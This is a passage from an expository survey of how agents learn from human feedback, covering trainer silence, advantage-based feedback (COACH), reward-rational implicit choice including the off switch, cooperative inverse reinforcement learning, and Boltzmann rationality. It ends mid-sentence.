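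A balanced trainer responds to nearly everything, with μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.1. Silence then has probability 0.1 whether the action was right or wrong, so it carries no information. A punishment-focused trainer has the reward-focused trainer's two values reversed, so silence suggests that the action was right. The strategy doesn't change how strong the evidence from praise or punishment is. At a 5% error rate, either one shifts the odds by a factor of 19, the same as in Advise with C = 0.95.

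Their first algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), starts with equal probabilities for all actions in a state. After each response it multiplies them by the likelihoods in the table and rescales them to add up to 1. The designer has to specify the trainer's strategy in advance. The second algorithm, inferring SABL (I-SABL), works out the strategy during training. Once explicit feedback has established the right action in some states, the agent can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there, and apply the result elsewhere. In each state, it repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

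α(praises − punishments) + β(silences),

where the counts refer to that action. The weights α and β come from averaging over all possible strategies in proportion to how well each explains the training so far. β is negative if the trainer tends to be silent after mistakes and positive if she tends to be silent after successes.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with volunteers who taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. A session counted as balanced if the volunteer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones, and as reward-focused if the volunteer passed the halfway mark only for the right ones. The other two categories covered sessions in which the volunteer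 passed it only for the wrong actions, or for neither.

| Strategy | Volunteers' sessions | Sessions by paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | 3 | 10 |

The right-hand column totals the results for four versions of the task, in which the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The learner's appearance made no significant difference, but the choice of teachers probably did. Loftin and colleagues recruited some volunteers from online groups for dog trainers, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. The figure of 125 sessions therefore does not show that most people teach this way. In both groups, some people used silence to mean "wrong" and very few used it to mean "right".

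Most people kept to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, 84.7% of sessions had the same strategy in both halves. The most common change, from reward-focused to balanced, occurred in 6.9% of sessions. One participant reported allowing mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punishing them once it had "learned". SABL and I-SABL cannot represent such a change.

In the first study, SABL learned the complete behaviour in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged the feedback as if it were a numerical reward. Loftin and colleagues had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, so it learned nothing from silence. Its lead came from the way it combined praise and punishment, and perhaps also from counting only the last signal for each action, which let people correct signals given by mistake. The second study tested the value of interpreting silence. I-SABL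 learned the complete behaviour in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Many of the trainers in that study were reward-focused, and those are the trainers with whom I-SABL can improve most on SABL.

In a grid world with simulated trainers, SABL's performance depended heavily on the strategy it assumed the trainer was using. With a reward-focused trainer, SABL needed 65 steps on average to identify the task when it assumed the right strategy and about 153 when it assumed a balanced one. When it assumed a punishment-focused trainer, it failed in most runs because it took silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL needed about 69 steps without being told the strategy.

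### Telling people what silence will mean

A designer could avoid having to guess what silence means by telling teachers how the agent will interpret it. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 people, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. With no instructions about silence, they pressed neither key for 30% of the actions. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same recordings again, mirrored so that they looked new.

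The researchers gave the labels to an agent that used the Advise formula with C = 0.7, and measured its average score over 1,000 games. On one of the two boards, the agent scored 354 without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with the labels people had given before hearing anything about silence. The agent scored higher with the human labels because the simulated teacher was based on only one winning policy and marked every other way of winning as wrong.

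Telling people that silence meant "good" lowered the score to 371, while telling them it meant "bad" left the score almost unchanged at 410. The pattern was much the same on the other board. The first instruction told people to press the "correct" key only when they were sure Pac-Man had made the best possible move, so the agent may have missed many useful labels.

The agent did best when it took silence to mean "good", even with labels from people who had been told the opposite. This seems to contradict the dog-training results, where silence usually meant "wrong" if it meant anything, but the recorded play was fairly competent. Cederborg and colleagues found that labelling every recorded action "good", without consulting a teacher, worked better than labelling every action "bad". An agent that takes silence as approval therefore gets some of its benefit from copying a decent player, and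 the experiment cannot separate this from any benefit of interpreting the teachers' silence correctly.

### Better or worse than usual

All 26 people judged recordings of an agent that was not learning, so their verdicts could not reflect its progress. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the agent did before.

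They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. A bad dog walked straight through the green, a middling dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the best route. Each participant watched the dog make the trip three times and judged every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The first two trips were bad, middling or good, depending on the group. The third was always middling, so everyone judged the same first step on that trip.

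People gave that step a mean response of +9.8 after bad trips, −18.3 after middling trips and −10.8 after good trips. If they judged actions only against a fixed target policy, the three means should have been about the same.

The advantage, Q − V, can reproduce much of this pattern. Suppose a dog has three possible actions in a state, with long-run values of 0, 5 and 10 that do not depend on what it usually does there. V is the average of these values, weighted by how often the dog takes each action. If the dog almost always takes the worst action, V is about 0, so the advantage of the middle action is about 5 − 0 = +5. If the dog almost always takes the best action, V is about 10, and the advantage of the middle action is about 5 − 10 = −5.

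| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of the middling action | Mean response in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action (0) | 0 | +5 | +9.8 |
| Middling action (5) | 5 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Best action (10) | 10 | −5 | −10.8 |

For a dog that takes the best action with probability p and otherwise the worst, V = 10p and the advantage of the middling action is 5 − 10p. A trainer who judges by the advantage would therefore praise the middling action until the dog chooses the best action half the time, and punish it after that. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to do this deliberately, rewarding a rough attempt at first and no longer accepting it once the animal can do better.

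The middle row of the table does not fit the advantage account well. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but it drew the harshest average response, −18.3. This was not significantly different from −10.8, but it was clearly below zero. People may have been comparing the dog with the best route as well as with its past behaviour, or punishing it for failing to improve. The experiment is good evidence that people do not judge by a fixed standard, but weaker evidence that they judge by the advantage.

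The advantage has two other properties that suit a human teacher. It shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts a good action, so the teacher can gradually stop praising that action without undoing what the agent has learned. This could explain why people often give less feedback as training goes on, though they may also be tired. The advantage also doesn't reward loops. Take the robot that always moves right in the row of cells, with γ = 0.9 and a programmed reward of 1 at the goal. Stepping left from cell 3 has an advantage of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, and stepping right again has an advantage of 0, so a trainer who followed the advantage would punish the step left and give no feedback on the step back.

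### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In standard actor-critic learning, one part of the program chooses actions (the actor) and another estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected (the critic). COACH replaces the critic with the person. If θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and f for the feedback, the update after action a in state s is

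Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α is the learning rate and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ so that a becomes more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the agent takes common actions more often and so updates them more often.

Suppose the robot keeps a preference score for each direction in cell 2 and chooses a direction with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. It starts with equal scores, moves right and receives +1. With α = 0.1, the score for right rises by 0.05 and the score for left falls by 0.05, which raises the probability of moving right from 0.5 to about 0.525.

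For feedback to improve the policy reliably, its expected value must be

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s),

where Q is the action value under the agent's current policy and v(s) can be any number that depends only on the state. The choice of v does not matter because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so shifting the feedback for every action in a state by the same amount cancels out on average. Setting v to zero gives the action value, and setting it to V gives the advantage. If the condition holds, and the agent visits states as the theory requires, COACH follows the gradient of expected return and converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

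*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap in this guarantee. COACH gives the tenth step of a run the same weight as the first, so in effect it ignores the discount factor, γ. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between a path that gives a reward of 10 at once and a path that gives 4 and then 10. The second path is better only if 4 + 10γ exceeds 10, which requires γ to be above 0.6. When the feedback consists of these rewards, COACH prefers the second path at any discount factor. Right-or-wrong labels can also lead it to a poor policy, though it should still converge with advantage feedback.

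Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t, and they offer proofs that it converges with rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages. The proof for labels sums a value of 1 for each correct step over infinitely many steps, so it does not cover a task that stops at the goal. In the row of cells, labels of 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left are the same as the rewards that made looping worth 4.74. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback in their own simulated grid.

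MacGlashan and colleagues also ran a comparison in simulation, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding certain squares. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises long-run reward, represented the reward view.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned well | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable once feedback also reached earlier actions |
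| Praise for each optimal action | Fell into reward cycles | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage | Slow, with 14% of runs still poor after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm performed best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH performed better than the others with feedback it was not designed for, but in the first case only after its settings were changed.

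They then used a game controller that sent +1, +4 or −1 to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for reaction time, the program applied each signal to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The +4 signal applied to actions much further back. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave a single +4 for the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

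TAMER, which learns to predict the feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several steps. It also tended to forget, and MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case to show why. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

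The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted. If the model predicts 5 for staying and 2 for moving forward, a single press worth 1 counts as evidence that 5 was too high. Once the prediction for staying falls below 2, the robot abandons the action that the trainer has just praised. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely. The case shows a real difference between the two interpretations, but its designers built it to expose TAMER's weakness. One of them was the only trainer in the robot tests and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved.

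COACH can be slow to break a habit. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) objects that COACH scales feedback by the policy gradient, which weakens the feedback when the agent has nearly settled on an action. If the robot in cell 2 moves right with probability 0.99, a press of −1 with α = 0.1 lowers that probability by only about 0.00002, compared with 0.025 for the coin-tossing robot. On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by changing the preference scores directly, which in the same example would lower the probability by about 0.001.

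### Can a teacher judge the agent's current policy?

The advantage depends on the agent's policy, which people can't see. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exactly the right feedback, and that in practice she estimates its policy from its actions. In their dog experiment, they told participants before training whether their dog was bad, alright or good and showed them examples of each, so the experiment did not test whether people can make this estimate.

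Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, come closer to a test. They had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round, the program picked a policy from a ready-made set to fit the corrections and proposed it as a replacement. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers scored each choice by how the two policies performed across 18 boards.

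When the new policy was worse overall, people who had watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time. This was worse than chance, even though they had been warned that updates could do harm. People who watched a board chosen to show the difference were right 72.7% of the time. Judging how the agent did on the corrected board was much easier, and the first group was right 89.8% of the time when the update had improved play there.

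A teacher may therefore have a fair idea of what the agent does in the current situation but a poor idea of what it does elsewhere. This is only a partial problem for COACH, because the advantage of an action compares it with what the agent usually does in the same state. But the size of the advantage also depends on what the agent does afterwards, in states where the teacher may never have watched it.

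People find it hard to extend what they have seen to new situations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten runs of an agent and then had to pick out its behaviour from a different starting point. Those who had seen randomly chosen runs were right 4% of the time. Those who had also seen what the agent did from deliberately altered situations were right 36% of the time. Each group had only ten people, so these figures are rough.

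Observers also see more purpose in a learning agent than it has. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people while they watched a simple program learn to cross a frozen lake. One said it "follows a system" and described a pattern of steps down and to the right. Others inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. The interviewers had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged such answers. A teacher who mistakes a random step for a strategy will compare the next step with a policy the agent doesn't have.

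Errors of this kind may be systematic. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) simulates teachers who know how the robot learns but not its initial beliefs or which features of the task it considers. Without a signal from the robot, these teachers greatly overestimated how well it had learned. If people do the same, a teacher who follows the advantage will set her standard too high and punish steps that are improvements. When the simulated robot showed what it had learned, the teachers could track its progress accurately in most cases.

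A constant error of judgement would do no harm if it changed the feedback for every action in a state equally, because COACH works with any v(s). Errors that vary between actions, or from one moment to the next, can do harm. Ji and Chen found that people's scores were inconsistent even within a single run, when the agent's policy had little time to change. A moving standard can explain why people's scores drift as an agent learns, but it can't easily explain differences that appear within seconds.

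## Third view: the signal is evidence of what the person wants

A press can also be a clue to the person's aim, which the robot doesn't know. The robot can work out which aims fit the person's behaviour and then plan how to achieve them. Researchers developed this approach for demonstrations before extending it to other signals.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Suppose cell 4 contains a charger, and a person steers the robot there from cell 1. The robot could copy her, using supervised learning to predict the move she would make in each cell. It would then learn to move right in cells 1, 2 and 3. Or it could use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour, instead of starting from a reward function and looking for good behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It might then conclude that she wants it at the charger.

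As long as the charger stays where it is, the two robots behave identically. If someone moves the charger to cell 1 and puts each robot in cell 3, the copying robot walks right into an empty cell, while the other plans a new route and walks left.

The second robot succeeds only if it inferred the right reward. "Reach cell 4" explains the demonstration as well as "reach the charger" does, and a robot that inferred "reach cell 4" would also walk to the right. Repeating the demonstration can't distinguish the two rewards, because the charger and cell 4 are always in the same place. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They treat reward as a weighted sum of features, and show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights uncertain if a second environment would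 allow contrasts between features that the first does not. In the row of cells, one demonstration with the charger in cell 2 would be enough to distinguish the two rewards.

The robot also has to keep track of whose reward it is learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee but should not start wanting coffee itself. The paper therefore gives the robot a fixed objective, to get the person what she wants, and lets it learn what that is.

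### A signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same reasoning to almost any signal. They treat the signal as a choice, even if the person never thought of it as one. To interpret it, the designer has to specify a choice set C, which contains the options the designer assumes the person had, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a behaviour of the robot. The grounding function is needed because the robot can estimate the reward of a path but not of a sentence or a push.

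The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. Someone who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model that Pref-GUIDE uses for pairs of clips.

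The robot then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) P(r).

To see how much evidence a demonstration provides, suppose a run in the row of cells lasts exactly three moves, so the person chooses among eight sequences. The robot considers two hypotheses. Under the first, she gives a value of 1 to runs that end in cell 4 and 0 to all others. Under the second, she gives a value of 1 to runs that end in cell 1 and 0 to all others. Starting from cell 1, she steers right, right, right. With β = 1, this sequence has probability e / (e + 7), or about 0.28, under the first hypothesis, since no other sequence ends in cell 4. Under the second, three sequences end in cell 1, and the one she chose has probability 1 / (3e + 5), or about 0.08. If the robot initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely, it should now be 79% confident that she wants it in cell 4. With β = 3, the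 same demonstration would make it 98% confident.

If she had picked this run over just one alternative, a run with three left moves, the figure at β = 1 would be 73%. The demonstration is stronger evidence because she passed up seven alternatives.

### Five signals under one formula

Jeon and colleagues work through ten kinds of signal. The table shows five of them.

| Signal | What else the person could have done | What each option stands for |
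|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Steer any other route | The route itself |
| Physical correction | Push the robot differently | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Instruction | Say something else | All behaviours that fit the words, each equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Press the other button | "+" stands for what the robot did, "−" for what she expected |
| Off switch | Let the robot carry on | "Off" stands for staying put, no press for finishing the path |

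**Corrections.** If someone pushes a robot arm away from a vase, the robot should learn more than that one position was wrong. The grounding function spreads the push along the path, so the robot can compare the whole bent path with those that other pushes would have produced. The function also keeps the start and end of the path fixed, which limits what the robot can learn. Suppose a robot is crossing a room that has a rug in it. A demonstration that goes round the rug is evidence that the rug is bad and that the goal is good, because some alternative routes never reach the goal. A correction provides no evidence about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

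A robot that stays on the bank of a stream obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but the person probably wanted something else, since she could have told it to stay put.

The formula captures this. Suppose the robot can stay, cross by a bridge or wade, and the person can say either "do not go into the water" or "stay where you are". The first instruction fits both staying and crossing by the bridge, so its average value is 0.5 to someone who wants one of the two. The second has a value of 1 to someone who wants the robot to stay and 0 to someone who wants it to use the bridge. With β = 1, a person who wants the robot to use the bridge gives the first instruction 62% of the time, and a person who wants it to stay does so 38% of the time. If the robot starts from even odds and hears the first instruction, it should be 62% confident that the person wants it to use the bridge. With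 β = 5, it should be 92% confident. A robot that only checked which behaviours fit the words would remain at 50%.

**Reward and punishment.** Jeon and colleagues rely on the finding that people judge a robot relative to their expectations, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment. A "+" means the robot's run was better than the one the person expected. If the two runs differ in value by 1 and β = 1, a press is as informative as an Advise label from a teacher who is right 73% of the time.

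However, the robot now has to know what the person expected. Choosing a standard of comparison is still difficult, but the designer has to write that standard down to use the formula.

The same method works for things that nobody meant as a signal to the robot. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path suggests that people avoid walking on the carpet. Even a reward function can be evidence. The programmer chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments she tested, so the robot has less reason to trust it elsewhere.

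### The off switch

Suppose the robot is partway along a path and the person can switch it off. Stopping is worth 0 to her, and continuing is worth either +1 or −1. The robot assigns each of these two values a probability of 1/2. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Value of continuing | Probability that she presses "off" | Probability that she lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27 | 0.73 |
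| −1 | 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 | 0.27 |

When she presses "off", the probability that continuing was bad rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

The expected value of continuing falls from 0 to 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, so the robot has a reason to stay off and to choose a different path tomorrow. If she watches and doesn't press, the same calculation gives a 73% probability that the path is good, so here too the absence of a signal is evidence.

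All of this assumes that she could have let the robot continue. Suppose she has to switch off every machine in the building at ten o'clock. She would then press "off" with probability 1 under either hypothesis, so the robot should stay at 50%. A robot that still believed she had a choice would multiply the odds against its path by e every night, and after three nights it would be 95% sure that a good path was bad.

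The assumed choice set can also be too small. Suppose she could have steered the robot onto another path worth 0.5 to her under both hypotheses. The probability that she presses "off" is now 0.33 if continuing is bad and 0.19 if it is good, so the press raises the probability that continuing is bad to only 64%. The correct probability after the same press is therefore 50%, 64% or 73%, depending on what else she could have done.

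### Showing and doing

So far the robot has assumed that the person picks an option for what it achieves, but a teacher may also consider what the learner will conclude from the choice. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook preparing chicken while a beginner watches. The cook may wash her hands conspicuously after handling the chicken to show that raw meat should not touch other food.

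Their model has two levels. An observer who sees a demonstration j infers the reward function R with Bayes' rule, assuming that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The teacher anticipates this and favours demonstrations from which the observer would infer the right R:

P(show j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α.

The sum runs over all the demonstrations she could give. At α = 0 she picks one at random, and when α is large she almost always picks the most informative one. For instance, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both correct examples of even numbers, but a learner who saw the first set would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

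Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. "Doers" earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. "Showers" earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching their moves without knowing the goal. One goal could be reached by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looks like heading for another goal in the lower right corner, so a teacher should prefer to go up first. For each of two such goals, showers took the more informative route in 1.82 of 3 attempts on average, and doers in 1.05 (p < 0.001).

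For the third goal, the model predicted no difference between showers and doers, but showers swerved on the way there more often (in 0.83 attempts against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that showers swerved to signal "I am now heading straight for it". The model therefore explains only some of what people do when they teach.

In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or make the participant lose 2 points, and participants knew which were which. Doers took efficient routes to the goal. Showers walked over more kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for doers. Both groups won about the same number of points, because detours over safe tiles lost none. The experiment therefore does not show how many points people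 would give up to teach.

The demonstrator walks back and forth to show that the tiles are safe, and does not want the robot to do the same forever. A robot that copied these loops would waste its time, and a loop here means something quite different from a positive reward cycle.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred more accurate reward functions from people who were showing how to do a task than from people who were only doing it, even though it assumed that everyone was only doing the task. A designer can therefore benefit from teaching without building a model of it. Learners who recognise that someone is teaching may learn even more. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on a special meaning once both sides understand that the actor is trying to convey something. However, a robot that assumed this of someone who was only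 doing a job would treat accidental behaviour as meaningful.

### Why the best performance can be a poor demonstration

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning turns this observation into a game with two players. The human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. Teaching and learning arise without being built into the rules, because the robot can earn more for the pair once it knows θ. The human may therefore accept a small loss now to help the robot learn it.

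In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes office supplies, and then a robot does. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She can make two staples, one of each or two paperclips. The robot watches her and can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Before watching her, it considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. She gets the most value on her own turn by making two staples, worth 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each. A robot that expects her to maximise her own immediate reward then infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

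With two staples, the combined total is 92(1 − θ), and with one of each it is 51. One of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A robot that knows she reasons this way will still make 50 of each when she makes one of each, so neither has a reason to change.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator performs the task as well as possible. This is a problem because a person who understands how the robot learns has a reason to violate that assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to do so.

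They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation, using a grid with several areas of high reward. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that area was. The instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret (p < 0.0001), which is the reward the robot loses by not knowing the true reward function.

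The robot learned best from these demonstrations when it assumed that the person was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed that she moved at random. If it assumed that she was almost perfect, many reward functions predicted the same single best route, so she could not show which reward function was hers.

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn, but real people rarely know this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) therefore suggests that with complicated robots, people may find it easier to perform the task well than to teach it optimally. The participants in *Showing versus Doing* adapted their routes without instructions on how to teach, but they were teaching another person, whose reasoning they could imagine.

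### Combining kinds of signal

A robot can combine different kinds of signal by multiplying their probabilities P(c | r), if the signals are independent once r is known. In the row of cells, the demonstration gave odds of about 3.7 to 1 that the person wants the robot in cell 4. If she then picks a run that ends there over one that ends in cell 1, the odds rise by a factor of e to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Each kind of signal can have its own β, since a person may be better at comparing runs than at steering.

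The robot can also choose what to ask for. Jeon and colleagues simulated this in eight grid worlds with 50 reward functions. At each of ten steps, the algorithm could request either a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were better for settling the remaining details. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and required fewer requests than comparisons alone.

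When a person can choose among several kinds of signal, her choice is also evidence of what she wants. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected its path, perhaps no correction would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of signal type a meta-choice. In a simulated world with lava, a robot that took the meta-choice into account ruled out more reward functions than one that considered only the signal. Its advantage grew as the simulated person chose more reliably between the two kinds of signal.

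Larian and colleagues looked at the same problem from the teacher's side, comparing how far demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops each narrow the range of possible reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed it most when the teacher gave five signals of a single kind, because each one rules out many alternatives. Comparisons narrowed it most when signals were unlimited, because a person can compare any two runs, even ones with different starting points. Emergency stops narrowed it least in both cases, because a stop only compares a run with a shortened version of itself.

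They then built a teaching algorithm that first picks complementary environments and then signals within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 small worlds that had the same reward function but different layouts. On ten layouts the teacher had not used, the robot had zero regret in the first set and almost none in the second, whichever kind of signal it had learned from. The robot always had more regret when the same number of signals was spread randomly across layouts.

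With random signals, emergency stops unexpectedly worked better than comparisons in the second set, which contained lava. A stop comes just before the robot reaches the lava, while two random runs rarely differ in how much lava they touch. The theoretical ranking is therefore of little use for predicting how well a small, unplanned set of signals will work. In all of these tests, the teacher was a program that knew the true reward function and made no mistakes, so the results show what a very good teacher could achieve.

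Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader test with more realistic tasks. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including robot walking and motorway driving. The feedback consisted of ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description, in which the simulated teacher scored or compared groups of similar situations. For each kind, they trained a reward model on 10,000 examples and trained an agent to maximise the reward that model predicted.

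In every environment, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training language models. Descriptions usually worked best and were least affected by noise, but the program calculated them from the true average reward of each group, which a real person could not do. A reward model's agreement with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the agent would perform. In one task, the agent reached almost expert level with a reward model that agreed poorly with the true reward, and in another it did badly even though the agreement was high.

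Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback when training a simulated cheetah to run, but when training a two-legged figure to walk, it did no better than the single kinds did on average. This does not test the rule that Jeon and colleagues propose, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging finished models, but it does show that adding more kinds of feedback does not always improve behaviour.

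### Learning from a person who is still learning

Reward inference usually assumes the person already knows what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering she prefers thrillers. An observer sees which films she chooses, but not how much she enjoyed each one.

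In their first model, the observer knows only that she improves, meaning that the average enjoyment she misses per film by not always choosing the best genre shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then learn her favourite genre and nothing more. If she picks a thriller every time, she may like only thrillers or she may like every genre equally, and no amount of observation can show which is true.

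To find her favourite, the observer can assume that her latest choice was the best one. Copying her in this way does almost as well as she does, so inference could not do better. Copying fails once the service stops offering thrillers, because the observer doesn't know what she would like second best.

In the second model, she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time. Now the observer can learn from how often she makes each choice. If she settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β = 1, then she values a thriller ln 2 (about 0.69) more than a comedy, and a comedy ln 3 (about 1.10) more than a documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the observer's estimates. The bound depends on how quickly she learns and how often she makes her rarest choices.

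The observer learns more in the second case because she keeps choosing films other than her favourite, and how often she chooses each one depends on how much she likes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this does not describe a person of limited abilities. To make mistakes at exactly the right rate, she would have to know the value of every option perfectly.

### People are not Boltzmann-rational

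The formula used in all the calculations above treats people's errors as random and assumes they become rarer as more is at stake, but people also make predictable errors that all go in the same direction.

Jeon and colleagues defend the formula as a way of assuming as little as possible. Suppose we know only that a person settles for options that are good enough, and that these fall short of the best by ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula has the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further information. A smaller ε corresponds to a larger β. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else about a person's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way, and it stops being a good reason once we know the mistakes they tend to make.

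Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula from principles instead. The central principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. If these odds depend only on the difference in value, and better options are always more likely to be chosen, then with three or more options the formula must be exponential. Pitis offers this as a rule for how artificial agents should choose and does not claim that it describes people.

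The principle fails when options are similar. Suppose two routes round a table, one on the left and one on the right, are equally good, so a person takes each half the time. If the robot's choice set also includes a second left-hand route one centimetre from the first, the formula gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3. The probability of going right drops from 1/2 to 1/3, although the person has no new reason to avoid that side.

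This affects the demonstration in the row of cells, where the robot became 79% confident that the person wanted it in cell 4. The designer gets that figure by treating all eight sequences of moves as separate options, three of which end in cell 1. If the designer distinguishes options only by their final cell, there are four, and the same demonstration makes the robot 73% confident.

Predictable errors are harder to deal with because more data does not remove them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a famous example from psychology. Most people who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three in four people prefer the wrong answer,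 a model with β = 1 gives that answer a reward ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the right one, and asking more people makes the model more certain of this difference.

Horter and colleagues respond by giving every judgement its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the algorithm sets

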